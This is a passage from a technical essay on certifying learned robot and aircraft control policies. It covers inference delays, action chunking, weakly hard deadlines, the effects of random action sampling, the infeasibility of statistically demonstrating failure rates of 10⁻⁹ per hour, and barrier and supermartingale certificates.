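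A cap on tokens or steps does not limit network delay, and a message sent over a radio link may never arrive. All the robot can do is wait for a set time and then treat the answer as missing. A certificate for such a system therefore has to show that the robot stays safe without the answer.

### Inference times of current models

Published inference times for VLA models range from about 13 ms to several seconds. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a model built for speed that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU. At the slow end, *vla.cpp* (2026) reports times for SmolVLA, a small VLA model, on four computing backends. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines measured GPU times with assumed network delays.

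| Model | Computer | Time per inference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaussVLA | RTX Pro 6000 | 13 ms | *GaussVLA* |
| π0.5, 2 steps | RTX 4090 D | 22 ms (mean) | Wu and colleagues |
| TurboVLA | RTX 4090 | about 31 ms (median) | *TurboVLA* |
| π0.5, 10 steps | RTX 4090 D | 62 ms (mean) | Wu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | Jetson AGX Thor, carried by the robot | 73 ms | Wen and colleagues |
| π0.5, 5 steps | RTX 4090 | 76 ms (mean) | Black and colleagues |
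| π0.5 | H100 in a distant data centre | 218 ms, including network | Wen and colleagues |
| OpenVLA, optimised for speed | A100 | 321 ms | Black and colleagues, citing Kim and colleagues |
| CoTinyVLA, with reasoning | L40S, shared by three trials | 1,370 ms (median) | *CoTinyVLA* |
| SmolVLA | Four backends | 111 to 3,653 ms, including network | *vla.cpp* |

None of these figures is a WCET. Most are means or medians, and several teams excluded the first runs, which are the slowest. The inference time of Wu and colleagues' ten-step version had a standard deviation of 6.2 ms over 620 inferences, although the number of steps never changed. Capping the number of steps limits the amount of arithmetic but doesn't remove the uncertainty about GPU timing.

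*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes finishing an inference within one control period as practically unattainable. GaussVLA's 13 ms inference would fit into the 20 ms period of a 50 Hz controller, but only on a workstation GPU, and it would leave 7 ms for cameras, communication and any inferences that take longer. The other models in the table need at least two periods at 50 Hz.

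### A buffer between the policy and the actuators

Most VLA models therefore output an action chunk, a sequence of future commands, from each inference. In synchronous execution, the robot carries out part of the chunk, then stops and waits for the next one. The SmolVLA robot in *vla.cpp* executed 25 commands at 20 Hz before each pause. Including the pauses, it averaged 17.7 commands a second with the fastest backend and 5.0 with the slowest. A robot arm can usually hold its position while it waits, but an aircraft cannot pause in flight.

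In asynchronous execution, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The policy writes its chunks to a buffer. Every 20 ms, a small separate loop takes the next command from the buffer and sends it to the actuators. This loop contains no neural network and only a few instructions, so engineers can bound its WCET with ordinary methods, provided the policy cannot delay it through shared memory or other hardware. The policy still has a deadline, because each new chunk must arrive before the old one runs out. If the buffer is empty, the loop needs a prepared response, such as handing over to a backup controller.

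Three numbers determine whether the buffer can run out. Let H be the number of commands in a chunk, s the number of commands the robot executes between the start of one inference and the start of the next, and d the number of control periods that an inference takes. Black and colleagues give the condition

d ≤ s ≤ H − d.

The left-hand side means that one inference has to finish before the next one starts. The right-hand side means that a chunk has to last until its replacement arrives. If the policy bases a chunk on an observation at time 0, the replacement arrives s + d periods later, so the chunk has to contain at least s + d commands. Together, the two conditions require a chunk to be at least twice as long as the inference delay.

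Suppose a 50 Hz controller uses chunks of 50 commands and starts a new inference every 25 commands. Each inference then has 500 ms to finish, the time it takes to execute 25 commands. This deadline leaves a wide margin if inference normally takes 100 ms, and it is far easier to guarantee than a deadline of 20 ms.

*DynamicVLA* (2026) tested delays beyond the limit. The model produced chunks of 20 commands and took about 6 control periods per inference, while the rule allows a delay of up to 10. Performance stayed stable with moderate added delays and fell only when the total delay exceeded 10 periods and the robot had to wait between chunks.

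### Real-time chunking

A full buffer guarantees that there is always a next command, but not that it is consistent with the previous one. Suppose an arm has to get past an obstacle. The old chunk takes the arm over the obstacle, and the new chunk, based on a later observation and different random numbers, takes it under. If the loop switches chunks halfway, the arm jerks. Averaging the two chunks can steer the arm into the obstacle.

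Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. On their robots, it works as follows.

1. Every 20 ms, the control loop sends the next command from the current chunk and stores the latest observation.
2. When the robot has executed at least 25 commands since the last inference began, a background program starts a new one. It takes the latest observation and the unused commands from the old chunk.
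3. The program predicts the delay d as the longest of the last ten delays. The robot will execute the next d commands of the old chunk whatever the policy computes, so the program treats them as frozen.
4. The policy generates a new chunk from random numbers in five flow-matching steps. At each step, a correction pulls the new commands towards the old ones for the same moments.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the control loop switches to it and skips the commands whose time has passed. The program records the actual delay for later predictions.

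The method resembles inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. The strength of the correction depends on the position in the chunk. If i counts the commands from 0, the weight is

- 1 for i < d,
- c(eᶜ − 1)/(e − 1), with c = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1), for d ≤ i < H − s,
- 0 for i ≥ H − s.

With H = 50, s = 25 and d = 6, the first 6 commands have a weight of 1. The weight falls from 0.88 to almost 0 over the next 19, so the policy can depart further from the old plan with each command. The last 25 have no counterpart in the old chunk.

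Black and colleagues first tested the method in simulation on 12 tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing. They added delays of up to four control periods and ran 2,048 trials per setting. Real-time chunking performed better under delay than the alternatives, and its advantage grew as the delay increased.

They then used π0.5 to control two robot arms in six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. They ran 480 trials, with ten for each combination of task, method and delay. The normal delay was about 6 control periods. Adding 100 ms raised it to about 11 and adding 200 ms to about 16. Throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time, did not fall at either added delay with real-time chunking, but it fell steadily with synchronous execution. Two methods that average overlapping chunks shook the arms so strongly at both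 added delays that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

The correction requires extra computation, which raised inference time from 76 to 97 ms. In the tests of *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), it made inference with π0.5 take 1.79 times as long. A later version, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), instead trains the policy to continue from d given commands.

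The prediction of d is the weak point for a certificate, because the longest of ten recent delays is a sensible guess but not an upper bound. If an inference takes longer than predicted, the robot executes some old commands that may differ from those in the new chunk, and the switch may be less smooth. If it takes longer than 500 ms, the buffer runs out. In the published algorithm, the control loop and the background program also share a lock so that they can't change the buffer at the same time. The program releases the lock during inference, but the loop may have to wait briefly before or after, and a timing analysis would have to bound this wait too.

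### Punctual commands from old observations

In the 50 Hz example, suppose a cup starts to slide just after the camera takes a picture at time 0. At 500 ms, the camera takes the next picture that the policy uses. If inference then takes the full 500 ms, the first command that responds to the slide comes at 1,000 ms. By then the robot has received 50 commands on time, all based on a picture in which the cup was standing still.

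In general, the reaction can take up to s + d control periods. With a delay d of 6 periods instead of 25, it takes up to 620 ms. If the policy starts each inference as soon as the last one finishes, s equals d and the maximum falls to 240 ms. This keeps the GPU constantly busy and makes the robot switch chunks more often.

Sensors and motors add delays that a faster policy does not shorten. On Wu and colleagues' robot, an image took about 50 ms to reach the computer, and the arm took another 15 ms to respond to a command.

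Wen and colleagues measured how acting on old observations affects success, using a simulated robot arm handling moving objects. They ran 200 trials per setting, with targets moving at up to 0.2 m/s. The robot executed five commands from each chunk at 20 Hz and paused during inference. With the target moving at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 ms reduced π0.5's success rate at putting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed the success rates by only a few percentage points.

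Part of the loss came from the pauses. With a delay of 200 ms, asynchronous execution raised π0.5's success at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, although the observations were just as old on average. Placing the bowl requires more precision, because it has to land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre and the plate moves 2 cm in 200 ms. At this delay, asynchronous execution did not reliably restore success for placing or grasping.

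This may explain why real-time chunking seemed unaffected by delay in Black and colleagues' trials. Shirts, dishes and cables mostly stay where they are until the robot moves them. Black and colleagues note that they did not test faster-changing tasks, such as walking, on real robots.

Some designs keep part of the policy up to date. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a slow module interprets the scene in the background, while a fast module recomputes the commands in every control period from the robot's current state. The commands therefore reflect the arm's current position, but the interpretation of the scene may still be old. *FutureRTC* (2026) anticipates future conditions to account for the delay between the moment a chunk is based on and the moment the robot executes it. No such method can anticipate an event that the last observation gave no sign of.

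### Delay margin and missed commands

How much delay a controlled system tolerates depends on how fast it moves. The delay margin is the longest constant extra delay at which a control loop remains stable. Suppose that the pitch controller turns the aircraft's nose back at a rate proportional to the error x it measured τ seconds earlier:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ).

This loop is stable if kτ is less than π/2. If k is 5 per second, so that the controller corrects an error of 1 degree at 5 degrees per second, the margin is 0.31 seconds. With a longer delay, the controller is still pushing the nose down after the nose has passed the target, and the swings grow. For linear loops in general, engineers calculate the margin by dividing the phase margin (the additional lag in radians that would make the loop unstable) by the frequency at which it applies. Delays that vary from cycle to cycle need a separate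 analysis, because they can destabilise some loops even if every delay is below the margin.

A policy that takes up to a second to react could not replace this controller. Its chunks can account for the aircraft's normal motion, but it would correct for a gust too late. It is better suited to choosing targets, such as a desired pitch angle, for a fast conventional controller to follow.

If a command is missing, the actuator can hold the last one or switch to zero. If the policy outputs action chunks, the actuator can instead use the buffered command planned for that moment. Designers also have to decide what happens to the late computation. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) compares two options. "Kill" stops the computation at its deadline and discards it. "Skip-next" lets it finish during the next period and uses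 the late result.

A weakly hard deadline may be missed in at most m of any k consecutive cycles. For a system with a single state variable, it is easy to work out which values of m and k are safe.

Suppose that each punctual command (a hit) multiplies the pitch error by 0.9 and each miss multiplies it by 1.105. If a share p of n cycles are misses, the error changes by a factor of

0.9^((1 − p)n) · 1.105^(pn).

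It shrinks in the long run if

p < ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.105/0.9) = 0.513.

The controller can therefore miss up to about 51% of its deadlines. With one miss in every two cycles, the error still shrinks, but by only 0.55% per pair of cycles. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (Gaukler, Rheinfels and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula for any rates of growth and decay.

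A system that is stable in the long run can still have large temporary errors. Limits of 5 misses in 10 cycles and 50 misses in 100 both allow misses in 50% of cycles. Five misses in a row multiply the error by 1.65, while 50 in a row, which last one second at 50 Hz, multiply it by 147. Fifty hits would then reduce the error to 0.76 times its original size, so the system counts as stable. But an initial error of 1 degree would first have grown to 147 degrees, and the aircraft would have stalled long before that. If the calculation holds only for errors up to 30 degrees, the limit of 50 in 100 is safe only for initial errors below 0.2 degrees, while the limit of 5 in 10 is safe up to 18 degrees. A useful requirement therefore also limits consecutive misses, and engineers have to check the largest temporary error as well as the long-run trend.

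### Systems with several state variables

An aircraft's pitch motion involves at least an angle and a rate of rotation, and the controller may have internal variables too. A hit then multiplies the list of state variables by a matrix A_H, and a miss multiplies it by another matrix A_M. Counting misses is no longer enough, because the effect of each matrix depends on the state produced by the previous ones.

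Gaukler and colleagues constructed an extreme example with three variables. A hit halves the first variable, adds half of the third to it, and resets the other two to zero. A miss also halves the first variable, but it writes 1,000 times that variable's old value into the second and moves the second's old value into the third. After a single miss, the large value is in the second variable, and the next hit erases it. After two misses in a row, the large value is in the third variable, and the next hit adds half of it to the first.

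This system is stable with at most one miss in any two cycles, even if hits and misses alternate so that half the commands are missed. If two hits are followed by two misses in a repeating pattern, half the commands are still missed, but the state grows about 250-fold every four cycles. If every command were missed, the state would eventually decay to zero. The instability comes from the order in which the two matrices occur, since neither causes it on its own.

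The joint spectral radius takes the order into account. It is the fastest long-run growth per cycle that any allowed sequence of hits and misses can produce:

ρ = lim (n→∞) max ‖A_n ⋯ A₂A₁‖^(1/n),

where each A is either A_H or A_M and the maximum is over all allowed sequences. If ρ is below 1, the state shrinks in the long run under every allowed sequence. If the only rule is a limit on consecutive misses, the calculation becomes simpler. *SparseJSR* (2020) combines each run of misses and the hit that ends it into a single matrix, and these combined matrices can occur in any order. For rules of the form "m in k", Vreman and colleagues use a graph that records recent hits and misses and excludes forbidden sequences.

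The joint spectral radius is hard to calculate exactly, so the software gives a lower and an upper bound. An upper bound below 1 proves stability. Vreman and colleagues applied the software to a model of an industrial process with three state variables and a conventional controller that runs every 0.5 seconds, and the table shows their bounds.

| Late computation | Command during a miss | At most 1 miss in 2 | At most 1 miss in 3 | At most 2 misses in 3 |
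|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Zero | 0.960–1.070 | 0.920–0.995 | 0.983–1.124 |
| Kill | Hold | 0.926–1.029 | 0.894–0.971 | 0.956–1.085 |
| Skip-next | Zero | 0.922–0.924 | 0.898–0.974 | 0.953–1.034 |
| Skip-next | Hold | 0.958 | 0.917–0.988 | 0.982–1.070 |

All four designs are safe when one deadline in three is missed. One miss in two is provably safe only if the controller uses late results, and the safety of two misses in three remains undecided. Neither holding the last command nor setting it to zero is always better. With skip-next and one miss in two, the error decays faster if the command is set to zero.

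Two obstacles remain before a weakly hard limit could support a certificate for a neural policy. The first is that these matrices describe linear systems, and a neural policy is nonlinear. Gaukler and colleagues' method can handle nonlinear systems if engineers can prove how fast the error shrinks after hits and how fast it can grow after misses. A linear controller that follows targets from the policy avoids this difficulty because the stability analysis then covers only the linear part, but someone still has to show that the targets are safe.

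The other obstacle is that the limit of m misses in k cycles must hold throughout the service life, which an average from tests cannot establish. If 1% of inferences are late, the late ones may be spread evenly or may all occur together when another program loads the memory, and only the second case threatens stability. To rule it out, engineers need an upper bound on the policy's running time, or a monitor that counts misses and takes the policy out of the loop before they reach the limit.

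## Actions drawn at random and the permitted probability of failure

A controller that sends every command on time can still send a bad one. If it draws its commands at random, critics doubt that test results carry over to the deployed system (premise 2) and that anyone can show a low enough rate of dangerous failures (premise 3). Designers can usually remove the random draw after training, or limit it so that no single draw is dangerous. Demonstrating the permitted failure rate remains just as hard, because it is also hard for controllers that never use random draws.

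### Why training uses random commands

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy that always gave the same command for the same observation would produce no data about other commands, so the training algorithm makes it vary them. Suppose the pitch controller draws a command u from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A common training rule then changes the mean by

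μ ← μ + α · R · (u − μ)/σ²,

where R measures how much better than expected the flight went after the command and α is a small step size. If the mean is 2 degrees and a draw of 2.4 degrees turns out better than expected, the rule raises the mean. If it turns out worse, the rule lowers the mean. Some algorithms also reward a large σ, so that the policy doesn't stop exploring too early.

Policies that imitate people are stochastic because human demonstrators often do the same task in different ways, and a probability distribution can represent all of those ways. Diffusion and flow-matching policies do this by turning different random numbers into different plans.

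Neither reason requires random commands in service. Exploration ends with training, and a robot needs only one good way of doing its task.

### The mean, the most likely command and fixed noise

If the policy outputs a single normal distribution, the simplest option is to send the mean and remove the random number generator, which makes the policy deterministic. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) treats a deterministic policy as a special case of a stochastic one, with all the probability on one command. Developers still have to test this version separately, because the training scores come from the version that samples.

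The mean can be dangerous when there are several good commands. Suppose a drone is flying towards a mast, and half of the demonstrators steered 20 degrees left and half steered 20 degrees right. A policy that has learned both has peaks at −20 and +20 degrees, but its mean is 0 degrees, which takes the drone into the mast. A network that can output only one normal distribution would learn this mean during training, and sampling from it would be no safer.

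The most likely command steers the drone around one side of the mast. But if the two peaks are almost equally high, a small change in the observation can switch the choice from left to right, and a drone that keeps switching flies straight ahead on average. Sampling a new command in every cycle is worse, because 50 independent draws in a second will average out close to zero. The drone has to keep to its choice, for instance by executing a whole action chunk or by giving the policy its previous choice as an input. The most likely command can also be hard to compute. A flow-matching policy has no formula for it, so a program would have to search for it within a time limit set by the designers.

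A simpler option for flow-matching and diffusion policies is to start every inference from the same noise, so that the plan depends only on the observation. However, setting all the noise to zero is a poor choice near the mast. Zero lies exactly between the noise values that lead left and those that lead right, so by symmetry the refinement steps may leave the plan in the middle. Developers should choose other values and test the policy with exactly those.

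### When random commands help

If a policy observes the full state of a system and nothing in that system adapts to the policy, some deterministic policy does at least as well as the best stochastic one. Random commands can help when either condition fails.

The clearest reason to choose actions at random is to be unpredictable to an opponent. A missile can intercept an aircraft more easily if the aircraft always evades in the same way. Random choice can also help when a controller lacks information. For example, a robot without memory may have to turn left in one corridor and right in another that looks identical. Any fixed rule leaves it stuck in one of the two, while a random choice eventually gets it out of both. Giving the robot a memory would also solve the problem.

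Random choices can also break ties. If two identical robots meet head-on and both follow the same deterministic rule, they may keep stepping to the same side of the corridor. If each picks a side at random, they have an even chance of passing at each attempt, so the chance that they are still blocked after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. Engineers can often remove even this chance, for example by having the robot with the higher serial number give way.

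None of these cases applies to holding an aircraft's pitch, so a pitch controller loses nothing in principle by using a deterministic policy.

### Logged seeds and repeatability

Designers who keep the random draw usually implement it with a pseudo-random generator, which computes each number from an internal state by a fixed formula and then updates that state. The starting state is called the seed, and two runs with the same seed produce the same numbers in the same order.

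The generator's state is part of the controller's internal state, so the policy is repeatable in the sense defined earlier. Investigators can reproduce every command after an incident if the flight recorder stores the seed and the observations, and if the arithmetic is also repeatable. A hardware generator that measures electrical noise has no seed, but the recorder can store its draws instead. At 4 bytes each, 180,000 draws per hour take up 720 kB.

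"Determinism" can also mean bounded execution time, traceability or predictable behaviour, which are separate questions. Drawing an action takes bounded time unless the generator can reject and redraw numbers without limit. Traceability does not depend on the generator. A logged seed can be used to explain what the controller did, but it doesn't make behaviour predictable because it doesn't limit what the controller may do next.

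This last point determines how far premise 2 is right. In flight, the generator's 5,000th number will coincide with a different observation than it did in the laboratory, so a successful test with one seed is little evidence of how the same seed will perform in different weather. Using the same seed for all flights does not change this. It also tempts developers to try a thousand seeds and ship the one with the best test results, which fits the seed to the tests. And if every robot has the same seed, two that start at the same moment will make the same "random" choices and fail to break a tie.

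A sounder approach is to treat the random number ε as one more input. The command u = μ(o) + σ(o)ε is a deterministic function of o and ε, and engineers can test or analyse it over the whole range of both. For the pitch controller, ε becomes a fourth input alongside pitch angle, pitch rate and airspeed. Test results then carry over no better and no worse than they do for any other function with four inputs. The non-determinism of a logged pseudo-random draw should therefore not concern an assessor, as long as the evidence covers every value the draw can take.

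### The budget for each decision

If each of the 180,000 decisions in an hour has the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophic failure, the probability of at least one such failure in that hour is

1 − (1 − p)^180,000 ≈ 180,000 p,

so the FAA's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour limits p to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did the same calculation for conventional software. For a program that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, they obtained 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

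A deterministic program's output for a given input is either always correct or always incorrect, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors occur at random times. A policy that draws no random numbers therefore still has a failure probability, and the limit on that probability still applies to it.

The random draw itself can easily stay within the permitted probability of failure. The probability that a normally distributed number lies more than 7.8 standard deviations from its mean is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the pitch controller's mean is 2 degrees and its standard deviation is 0.3 degrees, the probability that it draws an elevator angle above 5 degrees is 8 × 10⁻²⁴. In a real program, such a draw may be impossible. If the generator's uniform numbers are never smaller than 2⁻³², the Box–Muller formula can't produce a value more than 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

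The greater danger is that the network outputs a wrong mean or a very large standard deviation for an unusual observation. A few lines of ordinary code can cap σ, clip ε, and keep the final command within limits that the aircraft can survive for one cycle. Clipping ε to the range from −4 to 4, for instance, changes only about one draw in 16,000. With the command limited this way, no single draw can be catastrophic, so the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures no longer excludes the design on that ground. A wrong mean that stays within the limits for many cycles can still cause an accident.

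### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough to make this probability 0.05 or less, which gives

T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3.0/λ.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the test would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 342 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

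In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that this strict target is reasonable. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also mention a processor for urban trains that had to meet a target of 10⁻¹² per hour.

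Testers could instead fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, but the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on published data for six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold.

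This method has a further weakness for neural policies. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can rule this out. Retraining a network can change every weight, whereas a repair to conventional code usually changes a few lines, so it is harder to argue that the earlier test hours still count.

Computers have made one part of the 1993 argument obsolete. Butler and Finelli assumed that testing an input takes as long as processing it in service and that few projects can afford more than ten test systems. Thousands of copies of a small policy can now run in simulation, far faster than real time. Three billion hours contain 5.4 × 10¹⁴ decisions. A network like the ACAS Xu one, with 13,000 multiply-adds per decision, would need 7 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds, which a GPU sustaining 10 trillion a second would finish in about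 eight days. Simulating the aircraft would take additional time, but testing on this scale is no longer plainly impractical.

Such a test would show the failure rate in the simulator. To apply this rate to real flight, engineers would have to know that the simulator produces rare conditions as often as they occur in reality. If a type of icing occurs once in ten million flight hours and the simulator leaves it out, three billion simulated hours will include none of the roughly 300 cases expected in that much real flight. Engineers can also deliberately search for failures in the simulator, a method called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification, because it looks for counterexamples but does not prove that there are none.

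Statistical testing is practical for less critical functions. Showing that a function meets the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with 100 units running in parallel. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software of SIL 4 systems, while another part warns that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

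### Correlated failures

The budget of 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ assumes that decisions fail independently. This is realistic for the random draws, and it helps the designer. Suppose one bad elevator command is harmless and only ten in a row endanger the aircraft. If a share q of the draws is bad, the probability that a given ten in a row are all bad is q¹⁰, which is within the budget for any q up to 3.8%.

Errors in the network's mean, unlike errors from the draws, tend to persist from one cycle to the next. Observations 20 ms apart are nearly identical, so a network that is wrong in one cycle will probably be wrong in the next nine. Ten bad commands in a row are then almost as likely as one, even though each cycle has a new draw. Action chunks make the effects of a bad draw persist too, because one draw determines the whole chunk. A policy that starts a new chunk every 25 commands makes 7,200 draws an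 hour, and a bad one can last for half a second. Its permitted probability of failure is 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per draw.

When errors are correlated, counting situations is more useful than counting decisions. Suppose a certain kind of gust occurs once in 100 flight hours and the controller either handles the whole gust or fails. The permitted probability of failure is then 10⁻⁷ per gust. Testers who can realistically reproduce such gusts need 30 million failure-free trials, which is feasible in simulation. But they can test this way only for situations they have thought of.

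Correlation also limits what engineers gain from redundancy. If two controllers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If one in every hundred failures of the first coincides with a failure of the second, the probability is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence between separately written programs at such low rates. The case for independence seems even weaker for two networks trained on the same data, since a situation missing from the data is missing for both. Every aircraft in a fleet has the same weights, so one unusual weather system could expose the same error in many of them on the same day.

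### Barrier and contraction certificates

The alternative to testing is a mathematical proof about the closed loop, which is the policy and a model of the system it controls. Littlewood and Strigini considered software hard to validate partly because its output can jump when an input changes slightly, so testing one input reveals little about nearby ones. But a neural policy's output is usually continuous, and engineers can calculate a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input. A finite number of calculations can therefore cover a continuous range of states.

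A barrier certificate proves that a system never leaves a safe set. It uses a function h that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and it requires h to fall more slowly the closer the system is to the edge, for example

dh/dt ≥ −0.1 h.

If h is an aircraft's height in metres above a minimum altitude, this allows a descent of up to 5 m/s at 50 m, 1 m/s at 10 m and none at the minimum, so the aircraft can't go below it.

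The same idea can handle clipped random draws. In the last section's example, each punctual command multiplied the pitch error x by 0.9. Suppose that each degree by which the drawn elevator angle differs from the mean adds 0.1 degrees to the next pitch error. With a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees and ε clipped to the range from −4 to 4, each draw adds at most 0.12 degrees. An error of up to 1.2 degrees then never exceeds 1.2 degrees, whatever the draws, because 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.12 = 1.2.

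A contraction certificate proves that any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate, so the effects of small disturbances on the aircraft die out. In one dimension, an error that obeys dx/dt = −cx + w, with a disturbance w never larger than W, eventually stays within W/c. For larger systems, the proof needs a distance measure that varies from state to state. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) jointly train the controller and a neural network that provides this measure.

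The program computes guaranteed lower and upper limits for each entry of a matrix that describes how neighbouring trajectories move apart or together. For a quadrotor model with 10 state variables, checking every combination of these limits would take 2¹⁰⁰ calculations, but a theorem reduces the number to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Training the controller and verifying a 10-dimensional region took less than ten minutes. The result holds only while the quadrotor stays in that region, and showing that it stays there requires a separate proof.

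### Supermartingale certificates

Worst-case proofs need a limit on every disturbance. Designers can limit the random actions a policy draws, but they can't limit the wind, and no controller might pass a proof that had to cover the strongest conceivable gust. A supermartingale certificate uses probabilities instead. It assigns a number V(x) to each state x, with higher values for states closer to danger, and shows that this number falls on average.

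*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses such certificates to prove that, with probability at least ρ, a system reaches a target without entering an unsafe state first. The function V must meet four conditions.

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every state where the system may start.
3. V is at least B = 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
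4. In every state outside the target where V is below B, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed amount.

The bound follows in a few lines. Stop the process when it reaches the target or when V reaches B. Up to that point, the expected value of V never exceeds V(start). If the process reaches an unsafe state with probability P, these cases alone contribute at least P · V(unsafe) to the expected value, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore P · V(unsafe) ≤ V(start), or

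P(unsafe) ≤ V(start)/V(unsafe).

This is an instance of Ville's inequality, which also implies that a gambler who starts with 1 dollar, can't borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 dollars. To bound the failure probability at one in a billion, V has to be 1 at the start and 10⁹ in the unsafe states.

The published certificates of this type usually cover a single attempt to reach a target. An hour of continuous control is more demanding, because the wind keeps adding disturbances and V can't fall in every state. A common variant lets V rise by at most c per step on average and gives

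P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ (V(start) + cN)/V(unsafe).

Without clipping, the pitch controller's random elevator draws add an error with a standard deviation of 0.03 degrees in each cycle. If gusts add an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.095 degrees, the two variances add. The next pitch error is then 0.9x plus a disturbance with a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees.

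Let V(x) = e^(5x²). Its expected value after one cycle is 1.054 · V(x)^0.9, which is lower than V(x) whenever the error exceeds about 0.33 degrees. For smaller errors it is higher, by at most c = 0.054. If the flight starts with no error, V(start) is 1, and over the 180,000 cycles of an hour cN is about 9,700. If errors of 2.5 degrees or more are unsafe, V(unsafe) is at least e^31.25, or 3.7 × 10¹³. The probability of reaching such an error within an hour is therefore at most 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. V had to exceed 10¹³ instead of 10⁹ because the certificate must cover new disturbances in every cycle.

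### Randomness in the policy and in the environment

In this example, the random elevator draws account for 9% of the variance and the gusts for 91%. Switching to the mean command would reduce the combined standard deviation only from 0.100 to 0.095 degrees. The draws are the only disturbance whose distribution the engineers know exactly, because they programmed it. They must estimate the distribution of gusts from measurements.

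The mathematics can treat randomness from the policy and from the environment in the same way. Abate and colleagues take the expected value in their certificates over the policy's draws and the environment's disturbances together. Badings and colleagues assume a deterministic policy, so all the randomness is in the environment. They start from policies trained with algorithms such as PPO and SAC, which explore with random commands, and verify deterministic versions. One could extend their method to a policy that keeps sampling by including its sampling noise ε among the disturbances, as long as the program clips ε, because their proofs require bounded disturbances.

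The work of Abate and colleagues also suggests that certificates might come from the value functions that reinforcement learning often trains. A value function estimates the total future reward from each state, giving less weight to later rewards. They prove that, with suitable rewards, a simple transformation turns the value function of a successful policy into a supermartingale certificate. The result applies to requirements that the policy meets with probability one, and their experiments use small grid worlds with finitely many states.

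### The size of systems verified so far

Badings and colleagues represent V by a neural network and train it in a loop. A learner proposes a candidate V, and a verifier divides the state space into cells. At the centre of each cell, the verifier computes an upper bound on the expected next value of V. This bound must be below the lowest value of V in the cell by a margin that depends on the cell's size and on the Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the model. If a cell fails, the verifier splits it or returns it to the learner as a counterexample. The learner then adjusts both V and the policy, so the certificate applies to the adjusted policy, not the original.

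Very low permitted failure probabilities make V steep, and steep functions need tiny cells. For a success probability of 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the logarithm would have to rise to 20.7, so on this scale the target is not far beyond what they achieved.

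Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) prove similar bounds for continuous-time systems in *Training with Hard Constraints*. One of their models describes the forward, vertical and pitching motion of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft as it changes from near-hover to forward flight. The table gives the highest probabilities the two groups proved for each type of system.

| Source | System | State variables | Proved probability of success | Computing time |
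|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Four problems, including a pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 8 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 7 minutes |
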